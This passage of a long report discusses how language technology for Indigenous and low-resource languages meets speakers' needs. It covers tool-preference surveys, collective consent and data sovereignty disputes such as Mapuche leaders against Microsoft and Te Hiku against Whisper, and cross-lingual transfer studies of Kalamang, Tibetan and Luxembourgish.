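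Cooper and colleagues interviewed researchers in Australia, most of whom also put passing on culture first. All the interviewees said a project must start from something the community needs. Some added that developers should not neglect Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, which many communities use for work, schooling and health care. These are contact languages, more widely spoken languages that speakers of a local language use with outsiders.

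### What people want from each tool

Three of the studies report figures for each tool separately. They use different scales, so it is safer to compare the order of preference within a column than the numbers across a row.

| Tool | German dialects (share in favour) | Indonesian regional languages (score from 0 to 1) | Four endangered North American languages (share saying "useful") |
|---|---|---|---|
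| Search | 43% | 0.86 | – |
| Translation | 52% into Standard German, 25% into a foreign language | 0.77 | – |
| Speech to text | 61% into Standard German, 58% into dialect | 0.68 | 83% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | 25% | 0.70 | – |
| Voice or digital assistant | 71% if it understands dialect, 48% if it answers in it | 0.66 | – |
| Learning apps | – | – | 96% |

Germans were evenly divided over search, which Indonesians rated highest. Some Germans said they found it easier to type queries in Standard German. Germans rated speech tools favorably, and the creole experts and speakers considered them the most desirable, which makes sense for languages that people mostly speak.

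There is no sign of strong demand for chatbots, the tool most like a language model. In a 2023 survey in Germany they were less popular than voice assistants, and in a 2024 survey in Indonesia digital assistants came last. But chatbots have become far more common since then, and Al Kautsar and colleagues found that people who had not used a tool tended to rate it much lower, so respondents today might well be keener on them.

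### Bird's case against treating all languages alike

The linguist and computer scientist Steven Bird thinks that developers are wrong to build the same tools for every language. In *Centering the Speech Community*, Bird and Yibarbuk (2024) divide the world's languages by how people use them and pass them on. About 490 are institutional languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy. Children still learn 5,241 oral languages but no longer learn another 1,437. The median national language has 6.3 million speakers, while the median oral language in vigorous use has 12,900.

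In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird argues that people in small communities use different languages for different purposes. They tell stories, discuss family and teach children in the local language, and deal with banks, clinics and officials in a contact language. If they want information in the local language, they ask an elder. Bird concludes that translation and speech recognition should serve contact languages, and that the roughly 6,500 oral languages need a different approach. He adds that text tools are little use to people who do not write their language. With little data and no standard spelling, translation would also be poor, and companies would then ask the community for more data.

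Most of Bird's evidence comes from Arnhem Land in northern Australia. He arrived in 2016 hoping to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers, but people often didn't turn up for recordings. He and his co-author Dean Yibarbuk, a local elder, later ran six two-week workshops where Bird's team showed prototype tools. People enjoyed discussing words and their cultural meaning but soon tired of transcribing, and nobody said they needed machine translation. *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) quotes a similar finding from Canada by a researcher named Kuhn. Of the Indigenous communities Kuhn and his colleagues had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation to and from English or French. The others were more interested in tools for learning and using their languages.

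These reports need not contradict the enthusiasm that Mager and colleagues found, because someone who would never ask for machine translation may still tick a box saying it would be beneficial. In addition, the respondents in the Americas were activists, teachers and leaders, who tend to care more than their neighbours about where their language is used.

Some Indigenous people reject technology as a way of reviving languages. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) describes an Australian government meeting on digital solutions where Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, drew applause for saying that languages revive when people reconnect with each other and their country, not through an app. The paper also cites an Australian survey in which most people cared less about becoming proficient than about strengthening their connection to their language and culture.

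If Bird is right, developers could avoid much of the problem with transfer by improving how models handle contact languages and not trying to model small ones. But messages in a contact language can still reflect an outsider's outlook. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Aboriginal people to "stand apart from each other", although many lived in overcrowded houses. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have suited them better. The authorities had failed to consider how their listeners lived, and an assistant that spoke perfect Aboriginal English could make the same mistake.

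Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, also argue for supporting contact languages. They estimate that around 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English, and they are working on speech recognition for it, which could help people dictate messages or get through to a bank's automated call centre. This is a design project, and they did not survey speakers. They acknowledge that research on what speakers need is scarce, and that some might prefer to switch to standard English when talking to a machine. An Indigenous committee advises the project, but Google pays for it and chose its goal, so the project does not show that speakers asked for this technology.

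### Replies to Bird

Bird's argument works best where everyone speaks a contact language, but not everyone does, as Aissatou's case shows. Some people speak only a creole, and *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a translation project for creoles, names them as the main beneficiaries of translation. It also notes that many of them have limited literacy, so they might gain more from translated speech than from text.

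Bird answers that bilingual members of a community already interpret for the others. That may be enough for a tsunami warning, but a woman with a medical problem may not want to explain it to a neighbour first. A model that works in her language would let her get information privately. The outlook of its answers would also matter more, because nobody local would adapt them for her.

A second reply concerns schools and the state. The constitutions of Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages. Mager and colleagues point out that this obliges both states to translate laws and official documents, which they have not done. Machine translation could help human translators do this. Haitian Creole is used in schools and has had a language academy since 2014. Bird accepts that such efforts can bring a local language into wider use without harming its local role, and he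 does not want to confine any language to one category. His figure of 6,500 therefore describes how people use their languages now, which a community may want to change.

Some people want tools in their language for the prestige, and several of the respondents in the Americas expected translation to raise their languages' standing. Bird concedes that a dictionary app can matter to people as a mark of recognition, and that prestige affects whether a community keeps its language. A company can provide this benefit cheaply through transfer, since much of it comes from seeing the language listed as an option, but the benefit may not last once speakers see how the model writes.

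There is little evidence for the claim, often made, that young people will abandon a language that does not work on their phones. In Indonesia, 271 respondents born between 1997 and 2010 rated digital assistants about 3% above the average and translation about 1% below it, so they wanted much the same as everyone else. Age made little difference in the German survey either. In that survey, 54% thought that more technology would make their dialect attractive to younger generations, which is mostly a guess about other people, and only 31% said they would use it more themselves.

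The Indonesian results are also a problem for Bird's argument. The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated translation about 4% above the average and digital assistants about 9% above it. Many of their languages would count as oral in his scheme. He is probably right that many small communities have more urgent wishes than a chatbot, but this doesn't mean they would refuse one. His experience in Arnhem Land is good evidence about that place, but he says himself that it cannot simply be generalised to others.

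### Who answered, and what they were asked

These studies are least likely to include the people who would gain the most from a model in their own language. Lent and colleagues note that their posts excluded creole speakers who knew neither English nor French. All but one of the respondents from the Americas filled in the form in Spanish, and nearly all the Indonesian respondents used a computer or smartphone every day. Aissatou could not have completed any of these questionnaires. If bilingual people are less interested in such tools, the surveys may underestimate demand among people who speak only the local language.

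Activists may push the results the other way. About a third of the German respondents were involved in preserving their dialect, and these activists were more favourable to translation, spellcheckers and search than the rest. Blaschke and colleagues found that removing them hardly changed the ranking of tools. Mager's team could not make that comparison because everyone they surveyed was an activist, teacher or leader.

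Question wording and scoring also affect the results. The North American teachers said whether a technology "could be" useful, which is easy to agree with. The Germans rated how useful a tool would be for their dialect, and some may have been thinking of other people's needs rather than their own. Blaschke and colleagues considered asking whether respondents would use each tool, but left that out to keep the form short. The lowest rating on their scale was "not useful", so it could not distinguish people who thought a tool was pointless from people who thought it would do harm. In Indonesia, the researchers scored translation differently from the other five tools, by counting how many reasons for it a person ticked, so its second place is less certain.

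In some communities, a direct question may not get a reliable answer. Hutchinson and colleagues describe "gratuitous concurrence", in which Indigenous Australians say yes to an outsider even if they have not fully understood the question. Many also find direct questions awkward or offensive. Researchers there often use "yarning" instead, which is group conversation and storytelling. Yarning suits the setting better, but it does not produce percentages to compare with the German ones.

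The largest gap in these studies is that none asked people to weigh having a model in their language against the outlook it would bring. Al Kautsar's team asked about bias in AI, and Mager's respondents raised the danger of mistranslating cultural terms. A researcher could ask Susu speakers whether they would accept an assistant now if most of its advice came from French text, or would rather wait for one that drew on what Susu speakers say. Some would probably accept the first for medical advice but refuse it for advice about family. Until somebody asks, researchers can't treat support for "a chatbot in my language" as acceptance of the outlook that comes with it.

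### Wanting a tool and supplying the data

People who want a tool may not want to help build it. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) describes a website where speakers of Tamazight, the Berber language of North Africa, can contribute translations and recordings. The project was warmly received, but in 18 months it collected only 6,421 pairs of translated sentences and three hours of speech, about a fiftieth of the speech used to train the West African model. Most of the Tamazight contributions came from linguists and activists. Many speakers were not confident about writing the language, and its spelling is still being standardised.

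A low number of contributions does not prove that people reject the technology. They may be busy, unsure of their spelling or bored by the task. The most endangered languages may also have too few speakers. Liu and colleagues describe an imagined but realistic community that needs five years to record and transcribe 16 hours of speech, because its few fluent speakers are elderly and have other work to do for the language.

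Whether people want to take part also depends on the purpose of the recording. In Arnhem Land, Bird eventually asked people to show him around their settlement and explain what they saw, as they already did for visitors. Eight people recorded tours, about 100 minutes in total, and everyone he approached was eager to take part. They thought it worthwhile to teach a newcomer about their country, and nobody had to write anything. The recordings were to stay in the community, so they would not help a company train a model.

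Transfer lets developers provide a tool without collecting much data from the people who will use it. This suits speakers who want to use a model but don't want to help train one. But speakers who don't want their language in a model cannot keep it out just by declining to contribute data.

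## Settling who may consent and on what terms

Developers usually ask for consent one person at a time. A woman who records stories in Susu for a speech collection signs a form that lets the developer use her voice. But a model trained on her recording will also affect her neighbours, who speak Susu too but did not sign a form.

### Why one signature may not be enough

Some of the risks a speaker accepts when she agrees to be recorded fall on other people. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that language data can increase surveillance by helping states and companies understand what people are saying. A speaker's recording therefore makes her whole village slightly easier to monitor. She may also recite a ceremonial song that she does not have the right to share on her own.

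Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that individual data rights do little about such harms, because large technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. She adds that Indigenous peoples have long held that groups have rights. Campaigners for data sovereignty, a people's right to govern how data about it is collected and used, apply this idea to languages too. Under one of the Māori principles reprinted in The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, collective rights will in some contexts prevail over individual rights.

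A group that can overrule its members can also silence them. For example, a young woman who wants to publish her diary in Susu might need permission from people who disapprove of her. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, recommend ubuntu, an African ethics centred on community, but they acknowledge that concern for the common good has sometimes restricted individual rights. It seems reasonable to require the speaker's agreement for any recording, and also the group's agreement for songs and knowledge that members hold jointly. A group veto over everyday conversation is harder to justify, because it would also stop speakers who want to share what they say.

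### Finding someone who can say yes

A group can consent only if it is able to decide. Smart and colleagues write that developers tend to define a language's community as its fluent speakers. This leaves out people with strong ties to a language that nobody speaks fluently any more. A colonial border also divides Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger, so neither government can consent on behalf of all of them.

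Members of a community also disagree about whether to record their language. Chair has seen younger people who wanted to do so to feel closer to their families, and elders who said "absolutely not". She thinks developers must document a refusal clearly and accept it. But she admits that refusal leaves a "vacuum of governance", because the pressure to digitise the language continues and nobody has the authority to deal with it.

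Chair suggests involving state-recognised language councils and getting the approval of the chief or village headman, but either may be the wrong authority to ask. She notes that patriarchal norms can keep women from taking part in data collection, and a headman may well share those norms. The daughter-in-law who disagrees with her husband's family about her duties would gain little from the headman's approval. State-recognised councils pose a different problem because many Indigenous communities regard the state as the main threat to their language.

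In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Keoni Mahelona (2022), the chief technology officer of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku, asks people who build tools for their own language whether they are in a position to decide for everyone in the group. Mahelona also says they remain accountable to the community that the data came from. This accountability is easier to arrange than a mandate from everyone. A project can start with partial support if people who object later have somewhere to complain and some power to change it.

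### Mapuche leaders against Microsoft

In 2005 Microsoft agreed with the Chilean government to produce a version of Windows in Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people. Mapuche traditional authorities objected on 12 August in the *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005), which had seven signatories, most of them community chiefs. They wrote that only the Mapuche people could manage their cultural heritage, and that outsiders needed their free, prior and informed consent to use it. They accused Chile's education ministry, its Indigenous development agency and a university of granting themselves this right.

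The software needed one standard spelling, and the project used an alphabet called Azümchefe. In their letter, the signatories also objected to outsiders standardising the spelling and pronunciation of an oral language while Mapuche children still had no proper schooling in it. They acknowledged that Microsoft meant well, and asked it to revise the agreement and talk to them.

Microsoft presented the finished software on 30 October 2006. José Calfuqueo of the Indigenous development agency said it would help revitalise the language across the country and bring it into global digital culture (quoted in Zapata, 2006, *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias*). By late November Mapuche leaders were trying to take the company to court, in a case that raised the question of whether anyone can own a language (Long, 2006, *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft*, Reuters).

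A judge in the southern city of Temuco ruled that the case belonged in Santiago, where another judge was to decide whether Microsoft had a case to answer. Neowin's *Chilean tribe take on Microsoft over translation* adds that the company had already translated Windows into Mohawk, Quechua and Inuktitut without such opposition, and that many Chileans thought the Mapuche claim absurd. There appears to be no record of a ruling against Microsoft.

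The leaders had a weak legal case because Microsoft had used words and an alphabet, and nobody can copyright a word. They couldn't rely on individual consent either, since the dispute didn't involve any particular person's recording. Their moral case was stronger, particularly on spelling, which affects everyone who writes the language. But about 400,000 people spoke Mapudungun, and neither seven signatures nor a government agency's approval shows what most of them wanted. A language model raises the same spelling problem less visibly, because it will tend to use whichever spelling is most common in its data, without anyone choosing it.

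### Te Hiku and Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian. Te Hiku's language technology team responded with a long critique, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues' *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). In passages that The Open University reprints, they say they were at first excited about adapting Whisper into a bilingual Māori and English model. Then they asked where OpenAI had got the recordings. OpenAI had not said in its paper, and they inferred that the company had taken the recordings from the web without any right to build on them.

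They had two further objections, which would apply even if every recording had been free to use. One was that authoritarian governments could adapt an open model to spy on Indigenous groups. They also argued that only Māori should sell services in the language, since non-Māori had once tried to wipe it out.

*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The company had already made the model available for anyone to download, so it could not have recalled every copy even if it had accepted the criticism. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Chandran that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or give them access to it. Federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them,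 and much collection happens online.

The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru does not share Te Hiku's view of ownership. Commenting on an earlier dispute between Te Hiku and the translation company Lionbridge, he argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that no person, tribe or people owns the language, and that reviving it means getting everyone to use it everywhere. He also says that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, because it was competing with a larger company to digitise the language, and that Māori themselves charge for dictionaries. Yet he is wary of voice recordings, because speakers permanently lose control of them, and he told Chandran that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would be "re-colonised".

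These positions are consistent if we treat the language and the recordings separately. Anyone may learn and speak Māori, but a recording has a speaker, and often a broadcaster, who made it for a purpose. By that standard, Te Hiku's complaint about where the audio came from is strong, and its claim that only Māori should sell Māori-language services is weaker. According to RNZ, Te Hiku belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's Far North, so it cannot speak for all Māori on who should sell those services.

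### Aguilar Gil's case for a collective decision

Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist and speaker of Ayuujk (also called Mixe) from Ayutla in Oaxaca, Mexico, objects to grouping languages with dance and textiles. In a lecture reported in AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026), she reasons that a dance happens at a particular time, but people use their language all day, even to think and dream. She therefore calls languages "cognitive territories" and describes the violation of language rights as dispossession.

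If a language is like a territory, its community should decide together what happens to it. Oaxacan thinkers such as Floriberto Díaz had already described communal life as a community making decisions about its land through assemblies and shared work. Aguilar Gil extends the idea to technology. She asks whether AI is necessary at all, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and says communities must answer that for themselves.

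In an *El País* column of 6 October 2026, she wrote that nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI in a non-capitalist world where digital technology was a collective good, because all languages have an equal right to be used in every sphere. She worries that "we repurpose our languages to serve as vehicles for the capitalist system". She also complains that people who question AI as a way of reviving languages risk being called technophobes, and leaves open how to resist without falling into "a paralysing purism".

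The comparison with territory is weak in one respect, because a community loses the land a company takes but can go on speaking Ayuujk after a company trains a model on it. Aguilar Gil's argument is stronger when it concerns the effects of training, such as who earns money from the model and which spelling it spreads. Consent by assembly is also difficult in practice, because an assembly can decide for its own town, but Ayuujk speakers live in many towns and a model cannot include the language of one and leave out the next.

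Other Indigenous Mexicans want the technology now. *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* (Saldaña and Méndez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López addressed Mexico's Congress in his own language and proposed living digital archives and AI trained on elders' voices. A collective right to decide is compatible with his proposal, since a community could well choose it. In May of that year, 15 activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas to discuss whether and how to engage with AI. Such a meeting is a start, although activists are no more typical of their communities here than in the surveys.

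### What the instruments can enforce

Several organisations have tried to turn collective consent into rules. The best-known rules are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They were a response to older principles that encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse but do not address whose data it is.

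| Instrument | What it offers | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples | A right to maintain, protect and develop one's culture | Nothing directly |
| CARE principles | Four standards for handling Indigenous data | Nothing, unless a funder or archive makes them a condition |
| Traditional Knowledge labels | Digital tags that state a community's conditions of use | Nothing in law |
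| Kaitiakitanga licence | Conditions for using Te Hiku's tools | A contract with whoever signs it |
| Smart and colleagues' recommendations | Twelve practices for collecting language data | Nothing |
| Data commons | Shared rules for access to a community's data | Whatever its contracts and control of the files allow |

*Kaitiakitanga* means roughly guardianship. Anyone who wants to use Te Hiku's programming interface must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building collections of Māori text or speech, among other things. Under the licence published by Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, people who submit data remain its guardians. The project explains there that it doesn't make everything open because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools, so openness would mainly help others. A New Zealand government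 lab has made the licence its default for cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

The licence binds people who need something from Te Hiku, but not a company that copies Māori speech from another website, because that company never signed it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The labels have less force than the licence, although they help institutions that want to behave well. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached them to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 held in the Library of Congress.

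Smart and colleagues make broader recommendations. They ask researchers to find out what technology people need, work with them as partners and support existing projects. Before collecting any data, researchers should examine who holds power locally and who might be harmed. They should also settle who owns the data, since open-source data does not automatically belong to a community. The technology, and decisions about it, should be handed over to the community. Seven of the paper's fifteen authors worked at Google, so the recommendations may have some influence there, but they do not bind the company. Smart and colleagues also suggest assessing how a language project affects linguistic rights, and knew of nobody who had done this.

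The newest proposal is the data commons, in which a community sets shared rules for who may use its data and how the benefits return to it. UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research group, held a meeting on it in New York on 22 September 2026. UNESCO concluded that Indigenous peoples should have decision-making power from the earliest stages of design, according to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026). The meeting created no binding framework. Its follow-up is a six-month programme that offers five or six Indigenous-led projects mentoring, technical guidance and help with proposals to funders, according to The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*.

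Supporters call the commons a "middle path" to self-determination. In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Verhulst, Harris and colleagues warn against imposing one form of governance on every community, and say large institutions need to support communities in practice. Microsoft's role shows some progress since 2006, when the Mapuche leaders complained that nobody had consulted them. That role also means a company with an interest in the data is helping design the rules for access to it.

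### Communities that build their own tools

A community that builds its own model avoids some of these problems, because the people who collect the data also decide what to do with it. Te Hiku, the best example, has a speech recogniser that transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori and English with 82%, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. NVIDIA supplied the chips and the open-source software, so Te Hiku controls its data and the finished model but not all the technology they depend on.

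Masakhane works on a much larger scale, with volunteers across a continent that has over two thousand languages. Chair says participants were ridiculed when they first proposed African language technology. In the network's approach, speakers volunteer to help design datasets, alongside linguists, sociologists and local companies that can turn the data into products. Chair worries that large companies, now that they see a market, will push aside the people already doing the work. Some of these people already miss international meetings because they cannot get a visa or afford the flight.

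The scale of outside collection makes her worry plausible. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, to bring more languages into AI and reach over three billion people in five years. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the partners were still working out how to govern the coalition. It also describes the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share data on their own terms. The platform might suit groups that want control but cannot build a model.

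Few groups could copy Te Hiku. It has run a radio station for over 30 years, and the state is funding its language project for seven years. Māori make up around 17% of New Zealand's population, and the country's founding treaty protects their treasures, which by law include the language. The few remaining speakers of N|uu have none of these advantages. For them, community control would more likely mean an agreement with a trusted university than a model of their own. Community-run projects also have to settle the same disputes between elders and young people, although elders who object to Te Hiku's plans do know whom to contact.

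### Learning a language without asking its speakers

Licences and refusals work when a developer needs something the community holds. Peter-Lucas Jones, who heads Te Hiku, relied on this when he told a business forum that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Cross-lingual transfer makes his claim less true because it reduces the material a model needs in a new language, so a community gains less by withholding its own.

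The best-known demonstration involves Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, then had them translate new sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

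| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Person who studied the same materials |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Within months, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Current models would probably do better. But the human learner was a beginner with a book, so a model that only matches that person is still far from speaking like a Kalamang villager.

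The experiment also shows that such a project needs little permission. Eline Visser, who wrote the grammar after fieldwork with Kalamang speakers, co-wrote the paper, so the team had a way to approach the community that most developers lack. This connection made little legal difference, because the grammar is free to download and anybody could have given it to a model. The speakers explained their language to Visser for a linguist's book, years before a machine could use it to learn to translate.

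*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) later tested the grammar's explanations separately from its translated examples, and nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. This suggests that a community keeps more control than the Kalamang result implies if it has never published translated sentences. But most written grammars contain many translated sentences, and a community cannot withdraw a book that libraries already hold.

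Related languages raise a harder problem. Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori are close relatives of New Zealand Māori, and recordings of one could help a model learn the others. If one community agrees to supply data, communities that speak related languages lose some of their power to refuse, although nobody asked them. None of the instruments in the table addresses this, because each gives a community rights only over its own data.

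In a September 2026 lecture reported in Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026), Manuel Mager Hois presented transfer and grammatical knowledge as ways to build tools for Indigenous languages with little data. He also argued that communities should take part in designing the tools and help decide how others use the material. Developers can use these methods without giving communities either role.

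### What withholding still protects

Communities can no longer count on keeping their language out of a model, but refusing to share data still works well for protecting particular knowledge. A model can infer how a Kalamang verb works from a grammar, but it cannot work out the words of a ceremonial song that nobody has recorded. Communities that want to keep songs, medical knowledge or family histories private therefore have as much reason as before to keep them out of datasets.

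This makes strict control risky for a community's perspective. If speakers withhold everything and a model learns the language anyway, it will learn from what outsiders wrote, such as grammars, missionary translations and old ethnographies, and could become what critics of transfer fear, a fluent model with a foreign outlook. *AI and te ao Māori*, from New Zealand, describes an American AI "pocket companion" that could translate spoken Māori, although translation was not its main purpose. The paper concludes that Māori will end up in AI in any case, and that the remaining question is "who determines the ingredients".

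Their conclusion doesn't oblige anyone to hand over data. A community might prefer a clumsy model that speakers easily recognise as foreign to a convincing one that a company owns. With the clumsy model, the community can also still build something better, as Te Hiku did. But this choice works best for communities with the means to build. Others would probably protect their outlook better by supplying a modest amount of material under a contract, leaving out sacred or private content, than by supplying nothing.

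Developers could also ask for consent before they offer a product in a community's language. Smart and colleagues' first recommendation is to respect a community's decision about whether it needs a language model in its language at all, which concerns the product as well as the data. A company could ask before it lists Kalamang as a supported language, or have its assistant reply in Indonesian until speakers say otherwise. Blocking replies in Kalamang would shut out any speakers who wanted them, so it is hard to justify on the word of a few leaders. Asking before advertising the language takes little effort and gives speakers a say even when the developer no longer needs their recordings.

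## Choosing how the model learns the language

Once speakers have agreed to a model, the developer must choose what the model will learn their language from. The choice affects how well the model reflects their culture as well as how fluent it is, because some methods give it nothing that the community itself has said. The main distinction is between native text, which speakers write in their own language, and text translated into it from another.

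| Route | What it requires in the language | Where local culture can come from | How failure tends to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer alone | Nothing beyond what the model has already seen | Mostly outsiders' accounts in bigger languages | Fluent answers that are generic or wrong |
| Translating each question into English and back | A translator | The same accounts | Local terms disappear on the way |
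| Training on translated text | A translator that can handle millions of sentences | The same accounts, now in the community's language | Foreign phrasing, and missing slang and names |
| Continued pretraining on native text | Ideally hundreds of megabytes of text | What the community has written | Gaps where people wrote little, and some loss of general knowledge |
| A separate regional or single-language model | Far more text, and money | What the community or its neighbours have written | Thin general knowledge |

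Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on raw text, here in the new language. Developers often combine several of these routes.

### How much local culture English text contains

Zero-shot transfer can only carry over what the model learned from other languages, so its value for culture depends on how much information English text contains about a community. This is hard to study in commercial models because companies rarely publish their training data. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) therefore trained their own small model (0.5 billion parameters) for *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, so that they knew every document in its training data.

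The team first trained the model on about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with every character outside the Latin alphabet removed. They then continued training it on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, using about 750 million tokens each time. Half was ordinary text and half was sentences with English translations. In one version, each sentence appeared next to its translation, so the model could learn that the two matched. In the other, the team scattered the same sentences through the data as separate documents. Both versions contained the same words, so any difference in scores should come from the links between the languages rather than from better knowledge of the added language.

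The team tested both versions on multiple-choice questions about each culture, such as how many years pass between leap months in the Tibetan calendar. They asked every question in English and in the community's language. If the linked version did better than the other version in Tibetan, knowledge had moved from English into Tibetan. If it did better in English, knowledge had moved the other way.

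Knowledge moved both to and from English for Korean and Chinese, but mainly into English for Tibetan and Mongolian. The model learned facts about Tibetan life from Tibetan text and could use them in English, but English Wikipedia improved its answers in Tibetan only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is frequency. For each question, they retrieved the 50 most relevant documents in a collection and had a larger model judge which of them contained the answer. They then calculated a density:

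density = average number of documents containing a fact / number of documents in the collection

| Culture | Density in English | Density in its own language | Own language compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 2.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 times |
| Han Chinese | 2.97 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.84 × 10⁻⁷ | about the same |
| Tibetans | 1.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 62 times |
| Mongols in China | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 24 times |

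At these rates, the average Tibetan fact would appear in about 92 of every ten million Tibetan documents, but in only one or two of every ten million English ones. The explanation also fits individual facts. Those that transferred from English appeared 9.0 times on average in the English collection, compared with 4.2 for all the facts.

A further test suggests that the links from English worked. The team wrote 3,073 questions about people from English-speaking countries who had a Wikipedia page in English but in none of the other four languages. Asked in those languages, the linked versions scored 20% higher on average than the unlinked ones. So English knowledge can cross over, and little Tibetan culture did so because English Wikipedia contains little of it. (The questions kept names and places in English spelling, which probably made them easier to carry over than Tibetan facts.)

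English data may still be useful for Tibetan culture, because commercial models are trained on far more than 62 times as much English as Tibetan. The web collection behind XLM-R had 224 times as much English as Mongolian. If Mongolian facts were also 24 times as dense in its Mongolian text as in its English text, the English text would still mention the average fact about nine times as often in total. This rough estimate suggests that large models can learn a good deal about Mongolian culture from English, but only what outsiders have written down. The Tibetan and Mongolian questions came from a Chinese reference book on ethnic minorities, so they could not cover anything that nobody had recorded.

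The scores are weak evidence. Guessing gives 25%, and the model scored between about 23% and 32% in Korean, Chinese and Tibetan, and at most 40% in Mongolian. With 268 Tibetan questions, the standard error of a single score is almost three percentage points, as large as many of the gaps between versions. The pattern is more credible because it held over many stages of training, but a model that can barely answer in Tibetan provides poor evidence of what transferred from English. Larger models may also retain facts they see only once or twice.

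The densities are more convincing, but they also have problems. The team had to translate the Tibetan and Mongolian documents into Chinese before checking them, and they compared an English encyclopedia with collections of a different kind. These problems could change the factor of 62 considerably, but they probably don't explain all of it.

### Luxembourgish, where transfer should work

Tibetan is very unlike English, so it could be an unusually hard case. Luxembourgish is about as easy as a low-resource language gets. In *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe its advantages. It is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It has about 400,000 speakers but more Wikipedia articles than Yoruba or Igbo, which each have at least 50 times as many speakers. Luxembourgers also live much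 like their neighbours, so German or French text should seldom mislead a model about their lives.

Even so, commercial models write Luxembourgish less fluently than neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German, partly because of bad data. Philippy and colleagues checked four widely used collections of paired English and Luxembourgish sentences. They found that the sentence labelled Luxembourgish was in another language in 0.8%, 21%, 70% and 99% of the pairs, so training on the worst collection would teach a model almost no Luxembourgish.

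The team got better sentence pairs from a local news publisher that also writes in French and English. Automatic tools had failed there because the three editions have separate websites and their articles are not exact translations. The team matched articles on the same subject published within three days of each other, then matched sentences within those articles. This required someone who knew the publisher, but nobody had to translate thousands of sentences by hand.

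Transfer helped once good Luxembourgish data was available. Models did better when the examples in a prompt had instructions in English, French or German and answers in Luxembourgish than when both were in Luxembourgish. The researchers conclude that transfer and native data are both needed, since there is too little native data to produce a strong model alone.

The researchers treat Luxembourgish as a rough upper limit on what transfer can do for low-resource languages, though they acknowledge that this judgement is theoretical. It makes zero-shot transfer seem unlikely to work well for languages such as Susu, which lack nearly all of Luxembourgish's advantages. None of the work tested knowledge of Luxembourg's culture.

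### Translating the question into English and back

A developer with no money for training can have the model translate the herder's question into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. This uses the language in which most models reason best.

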